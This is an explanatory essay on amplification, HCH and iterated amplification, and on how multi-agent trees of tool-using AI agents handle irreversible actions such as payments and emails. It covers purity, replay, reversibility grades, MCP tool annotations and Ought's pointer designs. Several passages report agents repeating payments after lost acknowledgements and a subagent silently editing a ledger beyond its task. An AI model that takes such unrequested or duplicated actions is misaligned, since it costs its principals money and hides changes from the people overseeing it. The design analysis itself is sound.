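# Irreversible tool actions and the re-runnable questions of amplification

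## How amplification turns a hard task into many small questions

Amplification is an AI safety approach to training AI systems on tasks that no one person could do or judge. A person splits a hard task into smaller questions, gives each question to a copy of an AI model, and builds an answer from the replies. The copies may split their questions too, which can produce a tree of questions. Researchers developed these schemes between 2016 and 2018 for systems that only answer questions. Commercial AI agents now divide their work in much the same way, but they also send emails, move money and change code repositories.

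Amplification addresses the problem of getting feedback on hard tasks. Training a machine learning system requires a way to tell good output from bad, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can immediately score a plan for a city's transit system, and waiting to see how the system performs takes about ten years per data point. Trainers then tend to use something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to manipulate its users.

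The three researchers, who then worked at OpenAI, propose breaking the judgment into smaller questions instead. To compare two transit designs, a person can ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what might go wrong with each. Cost splits into construction, upkeep and disruption to the city, and upkeep splits into categories that a model can estimate one at a time. Someone still has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth, so each step that combines answers involves a value judgment.

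### A person who can consult copies of the same person

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a non-profit that studied this kind of decomposition, illustrates the tree with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You can also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who get 15 minutes each but run so fast that you see their answers immediately. If each copy can use 100 copies of its own, two layers of assistants bring the total to 10,101 people doing about 2,500 hours of work, while you still spend only 15 minutes.

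In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took this to its limit. Suppose a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to consult. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The calls form a tree, in which each node is one question or task given to one copy, together with what that copy returns.

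Nobody can build HCH, since the tree has no bottom. It serves as a definition of what a person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of that same person, and so as something for training to aim at. The link to training is clearest in the notation of Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Write Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and train M to imitate Amp(M). A better M makes the human with M better as well, so the target moves and training goes on. If the process ever settles, it settles where

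M = Amp(M),

that is, at a model that answers just as a human with that very model would. This fixed point is HCH. Hubinger attaches a strong condition: training reaches it only with a perfect predictor, which would take unlimited data, model size and training time.

An HCH tree is only as trustworthy as the way its humans answer questions, and a mistaken or harmful habit could spread through all the copies. The tree is also only as capable as decomposition allows. If some hard problems need an insight that no set of small questions can reproduce, a tree of any size will fail to solve them. The main open question about the programme is whether such problems matter much in practice, and that question doesn't involve tools or actions.

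### Training one model on the work of many copies

Iterated amplification is the trainable version. It uses an expert, H, and a model, X. Amplification combines H and several copies of X into a system, Amplify(X), so that together they answer better than one copy would alone.

On a question Q, the composite works step by step. H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and a copy of X supplies the subanswer A₁. H reads it, asks Q₂, gets A₂, and goes on for a fixed number of rounds, k. Then H writes the final answer, A. The whole exchange leaves a transcript:

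(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

An independent copy of X answers each subquestion. The copies don't have to run at the same time, and none needs information about what the others are doing.

The model X then learns to give A straight from Q, without the subquestions in between. AI safety researchers call this step distillation: one model learns to give directly the output that the amplified group produces. Since a human expert is slow and expensive, Christiano and colleagues also train a helper model, H′, to imitate the expert's part of the work. Four processes run side by side:

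1. Sample a question, let H and the copies of X answer it, and store the transcript.
2. Train H′ on the transcripts to predict what H does, meaning the next subquestion or the final answer.
3. Sample more questions, let H′ and the copies of X answer them, and store each question with its final answer.
4. Train X on those pairs by supervised learning, so that it predicts the answer from the question alone.

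At the start X answers at random, so H gets right only what H can answer unaided. X learns those easy answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those too, and the loop continues with X always a little behind the combination of H and X that it imitates. Each turn of the loop runs only one level of decomposition, but the depth accumulates because X has already learned the earlier levels. If all goes well, the end product approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, though nobody ever runs that team, and the trained model may solve problems by different steps.

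The process uses no external score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the subanswers. The loop therefore depends on H and several copies of X doing better than a single copy, though the margin can be small. In the 2018 paper's example, X can still learn from ten agents that together do 10% better than one.

The 2018 experiment tested the training loop on five toy problems about small mathematical objects. X had to apply a permutation of 64 elements many times over, evaluate a variable in a chain of 64 assignments, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a directed graph, and find the root of a tree. A hand-written algorithm took the place of the human. For the permutation σ it used the rule

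σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

so that to learn where 32 steps lead, it asked where 16 steps lead and then put the same kind of question again from that point. For distances in the graph, the algorithm sometimes asked X the identical question twice, checked both replies and kept the better one.

X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, with a modest slowdown at worst, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed far fewer examples from the decomposing algorithm than the comparison model needed true answers. Training also remained stable, even though a model that learns from a composite containing itself could easily have drifted or collapsed.

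The experiment is weak evidence about harder tasks, as Christiano and colleagues point out. A program did the splitting, so the experiment could not show whether people can break up messy real tasks, or whether a model could learn how they do it. The problems all had known solutions, but the method is meant for problems without known solutions to check against. The researchers expected that many real applications would learn a reward from the composite and train X to maximize it, but they did not try this. They also began with a pool of questions that already covered every subquestion the algorithm would ask, and a designer facing a real task would have to construct such a pool. Asking about a graph also leaves the graph unchanged, a feature that hardly deserved mention in 2018.

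### The same shape in present agent systems

An agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial tree of agents. A lead agent studies the user's question, makes a plan and starts several subagents. Each subagent searches within its own context window (the text that a model can take in at once) and sends back its findings. The lead agent combines these and may start more subagents if something is missing. On the company's internal research test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, but such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an ordinary chat.

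The pattern has since become a standard feature. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, all support it. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context and does not see the user's earlier conversation. It works from a message written by the main agent, which receives only the subagent's summary. Anthropic's manual says that, by default, subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. The company's guide for developers who build on the same software warns that "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents", so Anthropic lets them cap the tree's depth, the number of agents at work and the total cost.

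These trees resemble the one in the 2018 paper. A parent describes part of the task in words, and a child works on it without the parent's full history and returns a short reply. Some systems go further and use literal copies. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to act at every node of a tree of its own instances. After training on crafting puzzles of medium difficulty, it solved much harder ones, delegating up to ten levels deep. Each node earns a reward for success at its own task, as judged by an exact check, another model or the outcome of the whole task. This outside score replaces the expert's judgment used in iterated amplification.

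Amplification assumes that several copies of a model do better than one. This has now been tested, and it holds for only some models and tasks. Ding and colleagues compared delegating agents with single agents on 166 workplace tasks, 77 of which they judged to need no subagents. Most of the open-weight models became faster and more successful when they delegated, though at higher cost. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse when they delegated. Much of the waste came from redundant or unnecessary delegation.

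Present systems add the ability to act. Unless restricted, a Claude Code subagent can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. It can also use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Developers already separate agents by whether they can take such actions. In the workplace tests, some subagents could only read and explore, while others could write documents or operate external workflows.

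The agents also share an environment. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a guide to its hosted agents, describes agents that each have their own conversation history but share one filesystem and one set of stored credentials. Similarly, starting a subagent in OpenAI's Agents API does not create another environment, and subagents inherit the session's MCP tools and the credentials for them. One subagent can therefore overwrite a file that another is about to read, without any message passing through their parent. Nodes in HCH can't affect one another this way, because they interact only through questions and answers.

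A subagent's search in read-only research doesn't change the web, but an agent that modifies stored data changes the conditions for every later step. When Anthropic's engineers graded agents that modify data, they found it more practical to check whether the agent had reached the right final state than to judge each turn.

### The invoice task

A small invented example has both kinds of node in it. A company receives an invoice for $1,200 and asks an orchestrator, the agent at the top of the tree, to settle it. The orchestrator delegates four jobs:

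```
settle the $1,200 invoice
├── read the invoice     → supplier, amount, invoice number
├── check the ledger     → no earlier payment found
├── pay the supplier     → payment reference
└── email the supplier   → message sent
```

The arrows show what each subagent returns. The jobs run from top to bottom because nobody should pay before checking the ledger or write to the supplier before paying. The orchestrator receives four similar replies, each a line or two of text from a finished subagent. But after the third job the company has $1,200 less in its account, and after the fourth someone outside the company has read that the money is on its way.

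If the orchestrator doubts the amount, it can give the invoice to one or ten fresh subagents and compare what they report. The extra readings use some computation but don't change the invoice. If ten fresh subagents were given the payment job, however, they could send $12,000 in total. The 2018 training loop repeatedly put questions to copies of X, and its graph algorithm repeated the same query to get a better answer. Both were designed on the assumption that another call uses only computing time, which does not hold for an orchestrator with a payment tool. Which benefits of the tree depend on being able to ask a node again?

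## What makes a node re-runnable

When an orchestrator asks a node again, the only consequence is the extra computation if the node's answer depends only on the input the orchestrator recorded and the call changes nothing outside the node. Such a node is pure, in much the same sense that programmers call a function pure.

### Pure nodes and acting nodes

Write Q for the set of possible questions and A for the set of possible answers. A pure node is a map

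f : Q → Δ(A),

where Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over answers. Given a question q, the node returns the answer a with probability f(a | q). The question here means the whole recorded input, including the instructions, any attached documents, and the version and settings of the model.

An acting node needs a further ingredient, the state of the world, w. This stands for everything outside the node that could matter to the task, such as the ledger, the bank account and the supplier's inbox. With W for the set of such states, an acting node is a map

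g : Q × W → Δ(A × W).

A call takes a question and a world state, (q, w), and produces an answer and a new world state, (a, w′). A node is pure if w′ always equals w and the distribution of answers is the same for every w.

The difference appears at the second call. Two calls to a pure node are independent draws from one distribution, so the probability of getting a₁ and then a₂ is f(a₁ | q) × f(a₂ | q). For an acting node, the second call starts from the world that the first one left behind:

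(q, w₀) → (a₁, w₁), then (q, w₁) → (a₂, w₂).

Once a subagent has paid an invoice, a second subagent given the same task finds the invoice already paid. It will report the earlier payment if it is careful and pay again if it is not, but neither response independently checks whether the first payment was right.

The two conditions can fail separately. The subagent that checks the ledger changes nothing, but its answer depends on what the ledger contains at that moment. The ledger's contents are hidden state, meaning information that affects the answer but is missing from the recorded input. A subagent that adds a fixed line to a shared file and replies "done" always gives the same answer, but it has a side effect.

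The remedy for hidden state is to move it into the question. "Has the company paid this invoice?" becomes "Does the ledger as it stood at 10:00 show a payment?", which works if someone keeps the old versions. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the database researcher Jim Gray describes systems that address each item by name and time and never overwrite an old value, so an accountant can ask how the books looked at year-end. Even a full record of an effect doesn't prevent it, however, and Gray noted that it was unclear how to treat a cash machine or a reactor's control rods as a series of stored versions.

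People have hidden state too, because they remember. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a way to deal with this, which is to send successive messages to different workers and put everything they need into a shared written workspace. It also gives a reason for never altering data in place. A worker who can affect others only by replying has a clear job, which is to return whatever most helps the person who asked. It is less clear what a worker should do if they can also change things elsewhere in the tree.

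Many current agents resemble the worker who remembers, because they keep state from earlier sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that carry memories, task ledgers, permissions and credentials from one session to the next. A new subagent that loads such a store has the old memories even though its conversation is new. In July, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made some hidden state visible when they dropped the protocol's built-in sessions. They advise a server that must remember something between calls to issue an explicit handle, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model passes back as an argument. The record of a call then shows which basket the agent used but not what was in it, so a tool can run over a stateless protocol and still be far from pure.

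Randomness, by contrast, does no harm. Suppose ten subagents read a smudged invoice, and eight report $1,200 while two report $7,200. Their disagreement usefully shows the orchestrator that the first digit is doubtful. Purity requires only that all ten answers come from the same distribution, and they do. But if the first subagent left a note in a shared folder giving the amount as $7,200, the others may read it and agree, and their agreement would be poor evidence about the invoice.

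Caching offers a practical test of whether a node is re-runnable. Ought points out that a system can save a worker's answers and reuse them whenever the same input comes up. If the node is pure, nobody outside it can tell whether it ran or the system reused an old answer. A reused answer is not a new independent draw, however, so it can't count as another vote. If the node pays suppliers, the orchestrator can use a saved payment reference just as it would a new one, but the supplier doesn't get paid.

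### Replay, re-execution and fork

"Run it again" can refer to three different operations. Take a payment subagent whose first run went from (q, w₀) to (a₁, w₁).

Replay goes through that run again with its recorded tool results and calls no tools, so it returns a₁ and no money moves. An engineer can replay even an irreversible run as often as needed to find out where it went wrong, but repeating the replay adds no new evidence. Replay also needs a complete log. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains that replay assumes a program behaves deterministically between unpredictable events, such as an arriving message. A log of those events in their original order is then enough to recreate the run. For a language model, the log must also include the sampled text, so that replay can reproduce the run despite the random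 sampling.

Re-execution runs the node again from its saved input. The node may decide differently, and its tools act again. This can produce new evidence, but the saved input is only q. The world is now in state w₁, with the first payment already made, so the new run is g(q, w₁).

A fork is a deliberate new branch from a saved point. A developer might fork a run to see what the subagent would have done with a different instruction, q′, which is g(q′, w₀). This requires restoring the old world as well as the old conversation. Restoring the chat history to the moment before the payment does not put $1,200 back in the account, and two branches that share one bank account can interfere with each other.

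These complications don't arise with a pure node, because w plays no part. Re-executing it gives another draw from f(q), and forking it with a new instruction asks a different question. With acting nodes, the system has to know which operation it is performing. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing the choice whenever software restores an agent to an earlier point. If the agent repeats an earlier request, it should receive the recorded result. If it asks for something different, the system should block the call until someone explicitly declares a fork.

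### Grading actions by what can follow them

Purity is all-or-nothing, but actions differ greatly in how badly they violate it. Let x be an action that turns the world state w into x(w). The following tests assume that nothing else changes the world in the meantime.

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | x(w) = w | Look up an invoice number in the ledger |
| Idempotent | x(x(w)) = x(w) | Set the invoice's status to "approved" |
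| Reversible | Some available sequence of actions u gives u(x(w)) = w | Move the invoice to another folder |
| Compensable | No such u exists, but some available c restores a named quantity, up to a loss agreed in advance | Pay the supplier, who can refund the money less a fee |
| Irreversible | No available sequence passes either of the last two tests | Send the supplier a rival's confidential quote |

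Idempotence is separate from reversibility and compensation because it concerns repeating an action, not undoing it. Permanently deleting a file is idempotent, since there is nothing left to remove the second time, but nobody can undo it. Adding $10 to an internal budget line is easy to undo but not idempotent, since repeating it adds another $10. A designer therefore needs to ask whether the agent can safely repeat each action that changes something, and whether anyone can undo it.

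Idempotence is also a narrow guarantee. It covers only identical requests, and Zheng and colleagues found that agents restored to an earlier point tend to issue slightly different ones. It also doesn't cover repeats made after something else has changed the same data. If an agent marks an invoice "approved", a manager changes it to "disputed", and the agent then repeats its request, it overwrites the manager's decision.

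In the table, "available" means that the system, or someone it can rely on, can carry out the action in time. The equals sign can cover only the parts of the world that matter to the task. Every call uses electricity and leaves traces on some server, so under a literal reading no call would be read-only. The designer has to decide what w includes, and much of the difficulty in real cases comes from that decision.

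### Hard cases

A web search is read-only for the company that runs the agent, but it isn't pure, because the results change as the web does. Ought was willing to treat queries to Google or Wikipedia as pure when the information changes slowly compared with the time spent on the problem. That is reasonable for the boiling point of ethanol but less so for a supplier's bank details, which a fraudster may have altered this morning. Saving the results page gives later nodes a fixed input. A search also sends out information that can't be taken back. For example, a query that pairs a supplier's name with "insolvency" reveals something about the sender's concerns to the search company.

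Reading can have effects inside the company too. Suppose the accounting service logs each lookup and allows 100 an hour. The designer can leave the log entry out of w if nobody acts on it. But if ten subagents each make ten lookups to double-check the ledger, they reach the limit and the next subagent gets an error message. The earlier reads have changed the result a later node gets, so the remaining allowance belongs in w, and the lookup is no longer read-only by the test in the table.

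Deleting a backed-up file is reversible while the backup exists. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, the deletion becomes irreversible after that, even if the agent does nothing further. Even an early restoration loses any edits made since the last backup, and it doesn't repair a report that another program produced while the file was missing.

A force-push replaces the history of a shared code repository with the sender's version. Whether an agent can undo it depends largely on who has fetched the new version. If nobody has, an agent that kept the old version can push it back and restore the repository. If colleagues have already pulled the new history and built on it, the agent can restore the server but not their laptops. Each colleague then has to do some repair work, so the agent's action is compensable at best. If the push contained a password, the colleagues may also know it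 now, and changing it limits the damage but doesn't undo the disclosure.

In a bank transfer, ownership of the money changes with time. Suppose the bank lets a customer cancel within 30 minutes. Ten minutes after paying the invoice, the orchestrator can cancel and get back exactly $1,200. After 40 minutes the money belongs to the supplier, and the company can only ask for a refund, which the supplier may agree to, refuse or reduce by a fee. In practice the window can close early, because a supplier who sees the pending payment might ship the goods after five minutes, while the company still regards the payment as provisional.

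Some email systems offer a recall button, which may work completely if the message is unread. Once a supplier has read that the money is on its way, deleting the message doesn't make them forget it. A correction can offset a false statement about a payment, but it can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret.

The grade of an action therefore depends on when someone tries to undo it, who has observed its effects, and who owns the state that would have to change back. The tool's name doesn't show any of these. For example, a call to an email service can be reversible at 10:00 and irreversible at 10:01 because someone at another company opened their inbox.

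### Real actions and the output commit problem

Database engineers faced these questions decades before language models could use tools. In 1981 Gray, then at Tandem Computers, analysed transactions, which are groups of actions that must either all take effect or all leave no trace. Gray sorted actions into three classes. When the system abandons a transaction, it can ignore unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, but it must undo protected actions, such as ordinary changes to a database. Nobody can undo the third class, "real" actions. Gray's examples are operating a cash dispenser, operating the moving parts of an aeroplane's wings, and committing a transaction.

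Gray illustrated the distinction with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on the way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string served as a log that let Theseus undo the walk in, but it could not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

A system must hold back real actions, such as dispensing cash, until commit, the moment when the transaction becomes final. Until then it only records the actions to take. After commit it works through the list, and each entry has a number so that a restart partway through doesn't dispense the cash twice. If one transaction reads another's unfinished changes and commits, and the other then fails, the system has to undo a committed transaction, which is supposed to be permanent. Gray's solution was to hide changes from other transactions until they are final.

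A similar rule applies to distributed systems, in which many programs exchange messages and any of them may crash. A crashed program restarts from a saved state and loses whatever it did since that state was saved. This is tolerable if every affected program can roll back too, but a printer can't undo a printed character. Elnozahy and colleagues represent the outside world as a special process that never fails and never rolls back. Before the system sends a message to that process, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails later. They credit this "output commit problem" to Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini, who described it in 1985.

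Suppose the payment subagent on such a system decides to pay an invoice and sends the transfer, but the machine crashes before saving the decision. After the restart, the subagent's records show the invoice as unpaid. To prevent this, the system can save its full state before each transfer or log the events that led to the decision. In Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message can leave the system once every earlier message that contributed to it is in stable storage. The same problem arises for input. An outside source may be unable to resend a message, so systems commonly save each one before acting on it.

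These techniques protect against a narrower danger than the one that leads an orchestrator to ask a question again. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a failing program stops, and their survey excludes programs that carry on and behave wrongly. Under that assumption, the system only needs to keep a correct record of what it decided. But a subagent that misreads a forged invoice hasn't crashed. Its log can be complete and its saved states in order even though a fraudster has the $1,200. For agents, the rule must also cover the quality of the decision. An output is ready for release only when no later check could show that it should be withdrawn, or when someone has accepted that risk.

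### Labels and scores for tools

To follow any such rule, software needs to know which tools act on the world. MCP lets a server attach labels to its tools for this purpose. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the data model for the current version of the standard, includes four yes-or-no annotations:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
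| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may destroy things, do more damage when called twice and reach the outside world. The annotations for destructiveness and repeated calls matter only for tools that aren't read-only.

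The protocol does not enforce the labels. Under the specification, every label is a hint, and clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) pointed out in a March post that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Many servers supply no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. If the server is trustworthy, a client can use the hints to skip a confirmation or retry a failed call. For developers who need a guarantee, the project recommends network controls and sandboxes.

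Even if all four labels were accurate, they wouldn't show whether anyone can undo the action. Moving a file to a recycle bin may count as destructive even though the user can retrieve it in a second. A server could accurately mark sending an email as non-destructive because it only adds a message, but the sender may never be able to take it back. The labels are also fixed in the tool's description, while reversibility can change from minute to minute. In March, a group of maintainers and companies added to its agenda the question of whether a server should determine some annotations when the tool is called.

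Some researchers have tried to grade reversibility directly. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a checker that scores a proposed tool call between 0 and 1 before it runs. A person first writes a catalogue for the domain, which assigns each action to one of five tiers:

1. An action with an exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry (here a number between 0 and 1).
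2. An action that is reversible only under some condition scores w if the condition holds in the current state, and 0 otherwise.
3. An action with a compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss might stand for a cancellation fee.
4. An action that irreversibly uses something up scores 0.
5. An action with an external side effect scores 0.

The program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. In the main experiments, it vetoed anything below 0.80. At a confidence of 0.95, a compensation that loses 10% of the value scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails. The second tier can account for a deadline because the program checks the tier's condition against the current database, but that database is unlikely to show whether a supplier has read an email.

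Kang and colleagues tested the checker with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. It raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points. The retail results were mostly worse, and the reward of one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the vetoes prevented, so these results don't show whether the losses were worth accepting.

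The score also doesn't measure whether an action is correct or whether the user authorized it. If the catalogue lists email as an external side effect, the veto stops the invoice task at its last step, even when the message is accurate and the company wants it sent.

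## Three ways to fit a changing world into a question tree

The designers of amplification knew that some tasks would not fit a tree of pure nodes. When Ought compared designs for such trees, it noted that most assume the system affects the world only through its final answer. One of Ought's sample tasks is to advise someone on how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good. The tree may involve thousands of calls, but it outputs only advice, and a person makes the investment.

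Data inside the tree never changes either. A node can build a new list from an old one, but the old list stays as it was. Christiano gave a fuller version of Ought's reason for this rule, which is that any program that alters its own data relies on conventions about who may change what, and when. The copies in a tree would have to know those conventions from the start, but to answer a question they need only a general sense of what a helpful answer is.

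Suppose the subagent that reads the invoice can also correct the ledger, and it notices an entry for $1,020 that looks like a typo. The orchestrator asked only about the invoice, so the subagent can't tell whether it should fix the entry. If it does, the next subagent to check the ledger will find a figure that the first subagent changed without telling the orchestrator.

### Agents that stay as they were

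Christiano and Ought applied the same rule to the agents themselves. In basic HCH, a helper answers one question and disappears. A variant, strong HCH, lets the person who asked put follow-up questions to the same helper. Messages can also contain pointers, which are references to data or to other agents that a reader can pass on without opening.

Ought writes a pointer to an agent as @1. Sending a message to @1 produces a reply and a pointer, @2, to a new version of the agent that has a record of the exchange. The old version still exists and has no record of it. Programmers call this kind of data functional, because an operation returns a new value and leaves the old one unchanged.

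For example, the orchestrator shows @1 the invoice, asks for the amount, and gets "$1,200" and a new pointer, @2. It asks @2 whether the first digit is legible and gets an answer and @3. If it later wants the supplier's address from an agent that hasn't heard the question about the digit, it can go back to @2 as often as it likes. Every pointer is a saved point that the orchestrator can fork, and forking uses only computation.

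Ought remarks that "humans are not functional data structures". Nobody can save a worker's state of mind and resume from it twice. Ought instead gives the same written workspace to a different worker, who lacks whatever the first worker had in mind but didn't write down. A language model fits the scheme better because its weights stay fixed during a conversation and the saved text is enough to restore its state.

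In strong HCH, a person can return to the same helper indefinitely, so they may just keep asking it to continue. One long-running agent then does the work that the design was meant to split into small questions.

A bank account or a supplier has no saved version to go back to, so the outside world can't be another @1. Ought considered three ways to bring the outside world into a question tree.

### Treating a source as fixed

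The simplest way is to treat the source as unchanging, which Ought accepted for slow-changing reference sources such as Wikipedia. Each node gets a lookup function, and a lookup counts as part of the computation. In the invoice task, this works for reading the invoice and, if only a few minutes pass, for checking the ledger. Replay, re-execution and forks all work for both.

The approximation can fail without warning. If a colleague records a payment at 10:03, subagents that checked the ledger at 10:02 and 10:04 will disagree, and the orchestrator may attribute the difference to a misreading of the ledger. The approximation also doesn't help with making the payment or sending the email, because those jobs are meant to change something.

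### Pointers that work only once

In a conversation with a user, every message changes the situation. Ought pointed out that workers with direct access to the same user would interfere with one another. Its second idea is a resource pointer, written &1, that nobody can copy. A worker who passes &1 to a helper loses it. Sending a message uses the pointer up, and the reply comes with a new one for the next message:

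send(message, &1) → (reply, &2).

An agent pointer works in the same way except that @1 remains valid afterwards.

Programming languages have a similar device, linear types, which come from a logic devised by Jean-Yves Girard. *A taste of linear logic* (Wadler, 1993) explains the idea with a cake. In ordinary logic, someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, can conclude B and still have A. But if A is "I have a cake" and B is "I am full", getting to B uses up the cake. Linear logic therefore restricts contraction, the rule that lets a proof use an assumption twice, and weakening, the rule that lets a proof ignore one, so that each assumption is used exactly once. A programming language with linear types can check a program before it runs and reject it if it tries to use the same value twice.

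Ought's pointers need only the restriction on copying, because a worker who decides not to pay should be able to leave &1 unused. Values that a program may use at most once are called "affine". *Token Budgets* (2026) similarly adopts affine types for agents' spending limits, so that an agent can finish its task without spending its whole budget. The closest match to Ought's use may be the programming language Clean, which uses a related system for input and output, according to lecture slides from Utrecht University.

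In the invoice task, the orchestrator holds &1, a resource pointer for the bank account, and passes it to the payment subagent, which pays and returns a payment reference and &2. An engineer can still replay this from the log. Re-executing the payment subagent from its saved input fails because that input contains &1, which no longer works. This prevents an accidental second payment, but also a second opinion from the same starting point. A fork also fails, since both branches would need &1. The subagent that reads the invoice holds no resource pointer, so it can still be re-run.

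The protection also depends on the issuer of the pointers. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested single-use authorization tokens, which closely resemble these pointers. In their example, a user confirms a $500 transfer and the money moves, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent then requests another token, and an issuer that tracks only used tokens supplies one, so the money moves a second time.

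In their tests, agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes, and in 58% of those where the acknowledgement was lost. Single-use tokens stopped every reuse of an old token, but the issuer supplied a new one for each repeated request. Two designs that kept a lasting record of the action and the user's confirmation stopped all the repeats if the receiving service was idempotent. For resource pointers, this means that something outside the tree must record that the company has already paid this invoice, and must not issue another &1 for it.

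That memory also has to recognize the same payment when the request is worded differently. On a separate set of equivalent requests, Xu and colleagues found that rules written for each tool cut the share that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### Indirection

Ought's third idea, indirection, moves the interaction outside the tree. The top question becomes "What should the system do next?", and it comes with a pointer to everything observed so far. The tree returns a proposal, and something outside the tree carries it out and adds the result to the record. The whole tree then runs again on the longer record. Donovan, commenting on Christiano's version of the idea, suggested that without indirection the tree would start from the specific question someone wants answered.

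The invoice task would take four runs:

| Run | Record at the start | Proposal | Result added to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice | Look up the invoice number in the ledger | No earlier payment |
| 2 | The above and the ledger result | Pay the supplier $1,200 | Payment reference |
| 3 | The above and the payment reference | Email the supplier | Message sent |
| 4 | The above and the email receipt | Stop | None |

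All three kinds of re-running still work for the reasoning. An engineer can replay run 2, or re-execute it ten times to get ten independent proposals, without moving any money, even if the company paid the invoice weeks ago. The engineer can also fork the run by adding an earlier payment to the record, to see whether the tree would still propose to pay. But the company can't carry out a forked proposal in the world as it was before it paid the invoice.

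Ought also allows each run to pass some state to the next. This can save work, but it weakens the check, because every later run may rely on a mistaken note from run 1.

Some current agent software has a similar structure. In *L3M* (2026), an agent's only memory of its sessions is a log that the software can add to but never deletes from. The model's input is a pure function of this log. The software uses the log to determine what should happen next, stores that decision, and only then starts the model call or the tool, which runs externally and returns its result.

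*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes another log-based framework, in which replay is exact but re-execution is not. Reconstructing a model's input from a log takes little compute, whereas Ought's proposal recomputes every answer in the tree.

### The cost of running the tree again

Suppose a task takes 20 interactions with the world and each run of the tree takes 1,000 calls. Running the full tree every time takes 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 calls. If only 5% of the answers go stale after each new observation and the system reuses the rest, the first run takes 1,000 calls and each of the other 19 takes 50:

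1,000 + 19 × 50 = 1,950.

N interactions with a tree of C calls require C × (1 + s(N − 1)) calls in total, where s is the share of the tree's calls that goes stale each time.

In Ought's sketch, the system keeps every node's workspace and tracks which nodes used each part of the record. When a part changes, the system marks the nodes that used it as stale. A stale node runs again, and if its answer changes, its parent becomes stale too. Ought likened this to self-adjusting computation, in which a program updates its output after a small change in the input without starting over.

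The savings can be large. A tree in which each node asks ten subquestions, three levels below the root, has 1,111 nodes. A change that affects one node at the bottom can make at most four nodes stale. *Inherit-MAS* (2026) applies the same principle to teams of agents. After an edit to their workflow, the system checks dependencies and restores the recorded results that are still valid.

Whether 5% is realistic depends on how nodes receive the record. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) points out that caches typically identify a saved result by a fingerprint of its whole input, so a change to any field makes it unusable. If every node had the full record in its prompt, each new observation would make all 1,000 answers stale, and the total would return to 20,000 calls. Ought's pointers avoid this, because a node that never opened the new observation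 can't depend on it.

Some observations, however, affect almost everything. If the company learns that someone hijacked the supplier's email account last week, most earlier answers about the invoice need to be rechecked. A smaller difficulty is that a language model may state the same fact in new words when a stale node is re-run, so a system that only compares the text would re-run the parent unnecessarily.

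### Letting only the root act

Indirection suggests a rule for agent systems in general: nodes return proposals, and only the root's proposal leads to an action. Write R for the set of possible records, P for the set of proposals and O for the set of observations. The tree and the executor outside it are then

T : R → Δ(P) and E : P × W → Δ(O × W).

If a node is pure apart from its calls to helpers, and all its helpers are pure, then the node is pure too. Applying this rule from the bottom of the tree upward shows that each parent is pure, and finally that T is. All the side effects are in E, which can be a simple program that makes no decisions. The orchestrator can therefore re-run all the reasoning at will, however large the tree is.

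Meta-execution, Christiano's preferred form of amplification, already worked this way. Copies of an agent answered the question of what an agent in a given state should do after a given input. The system then carried out the answer and updated the state.

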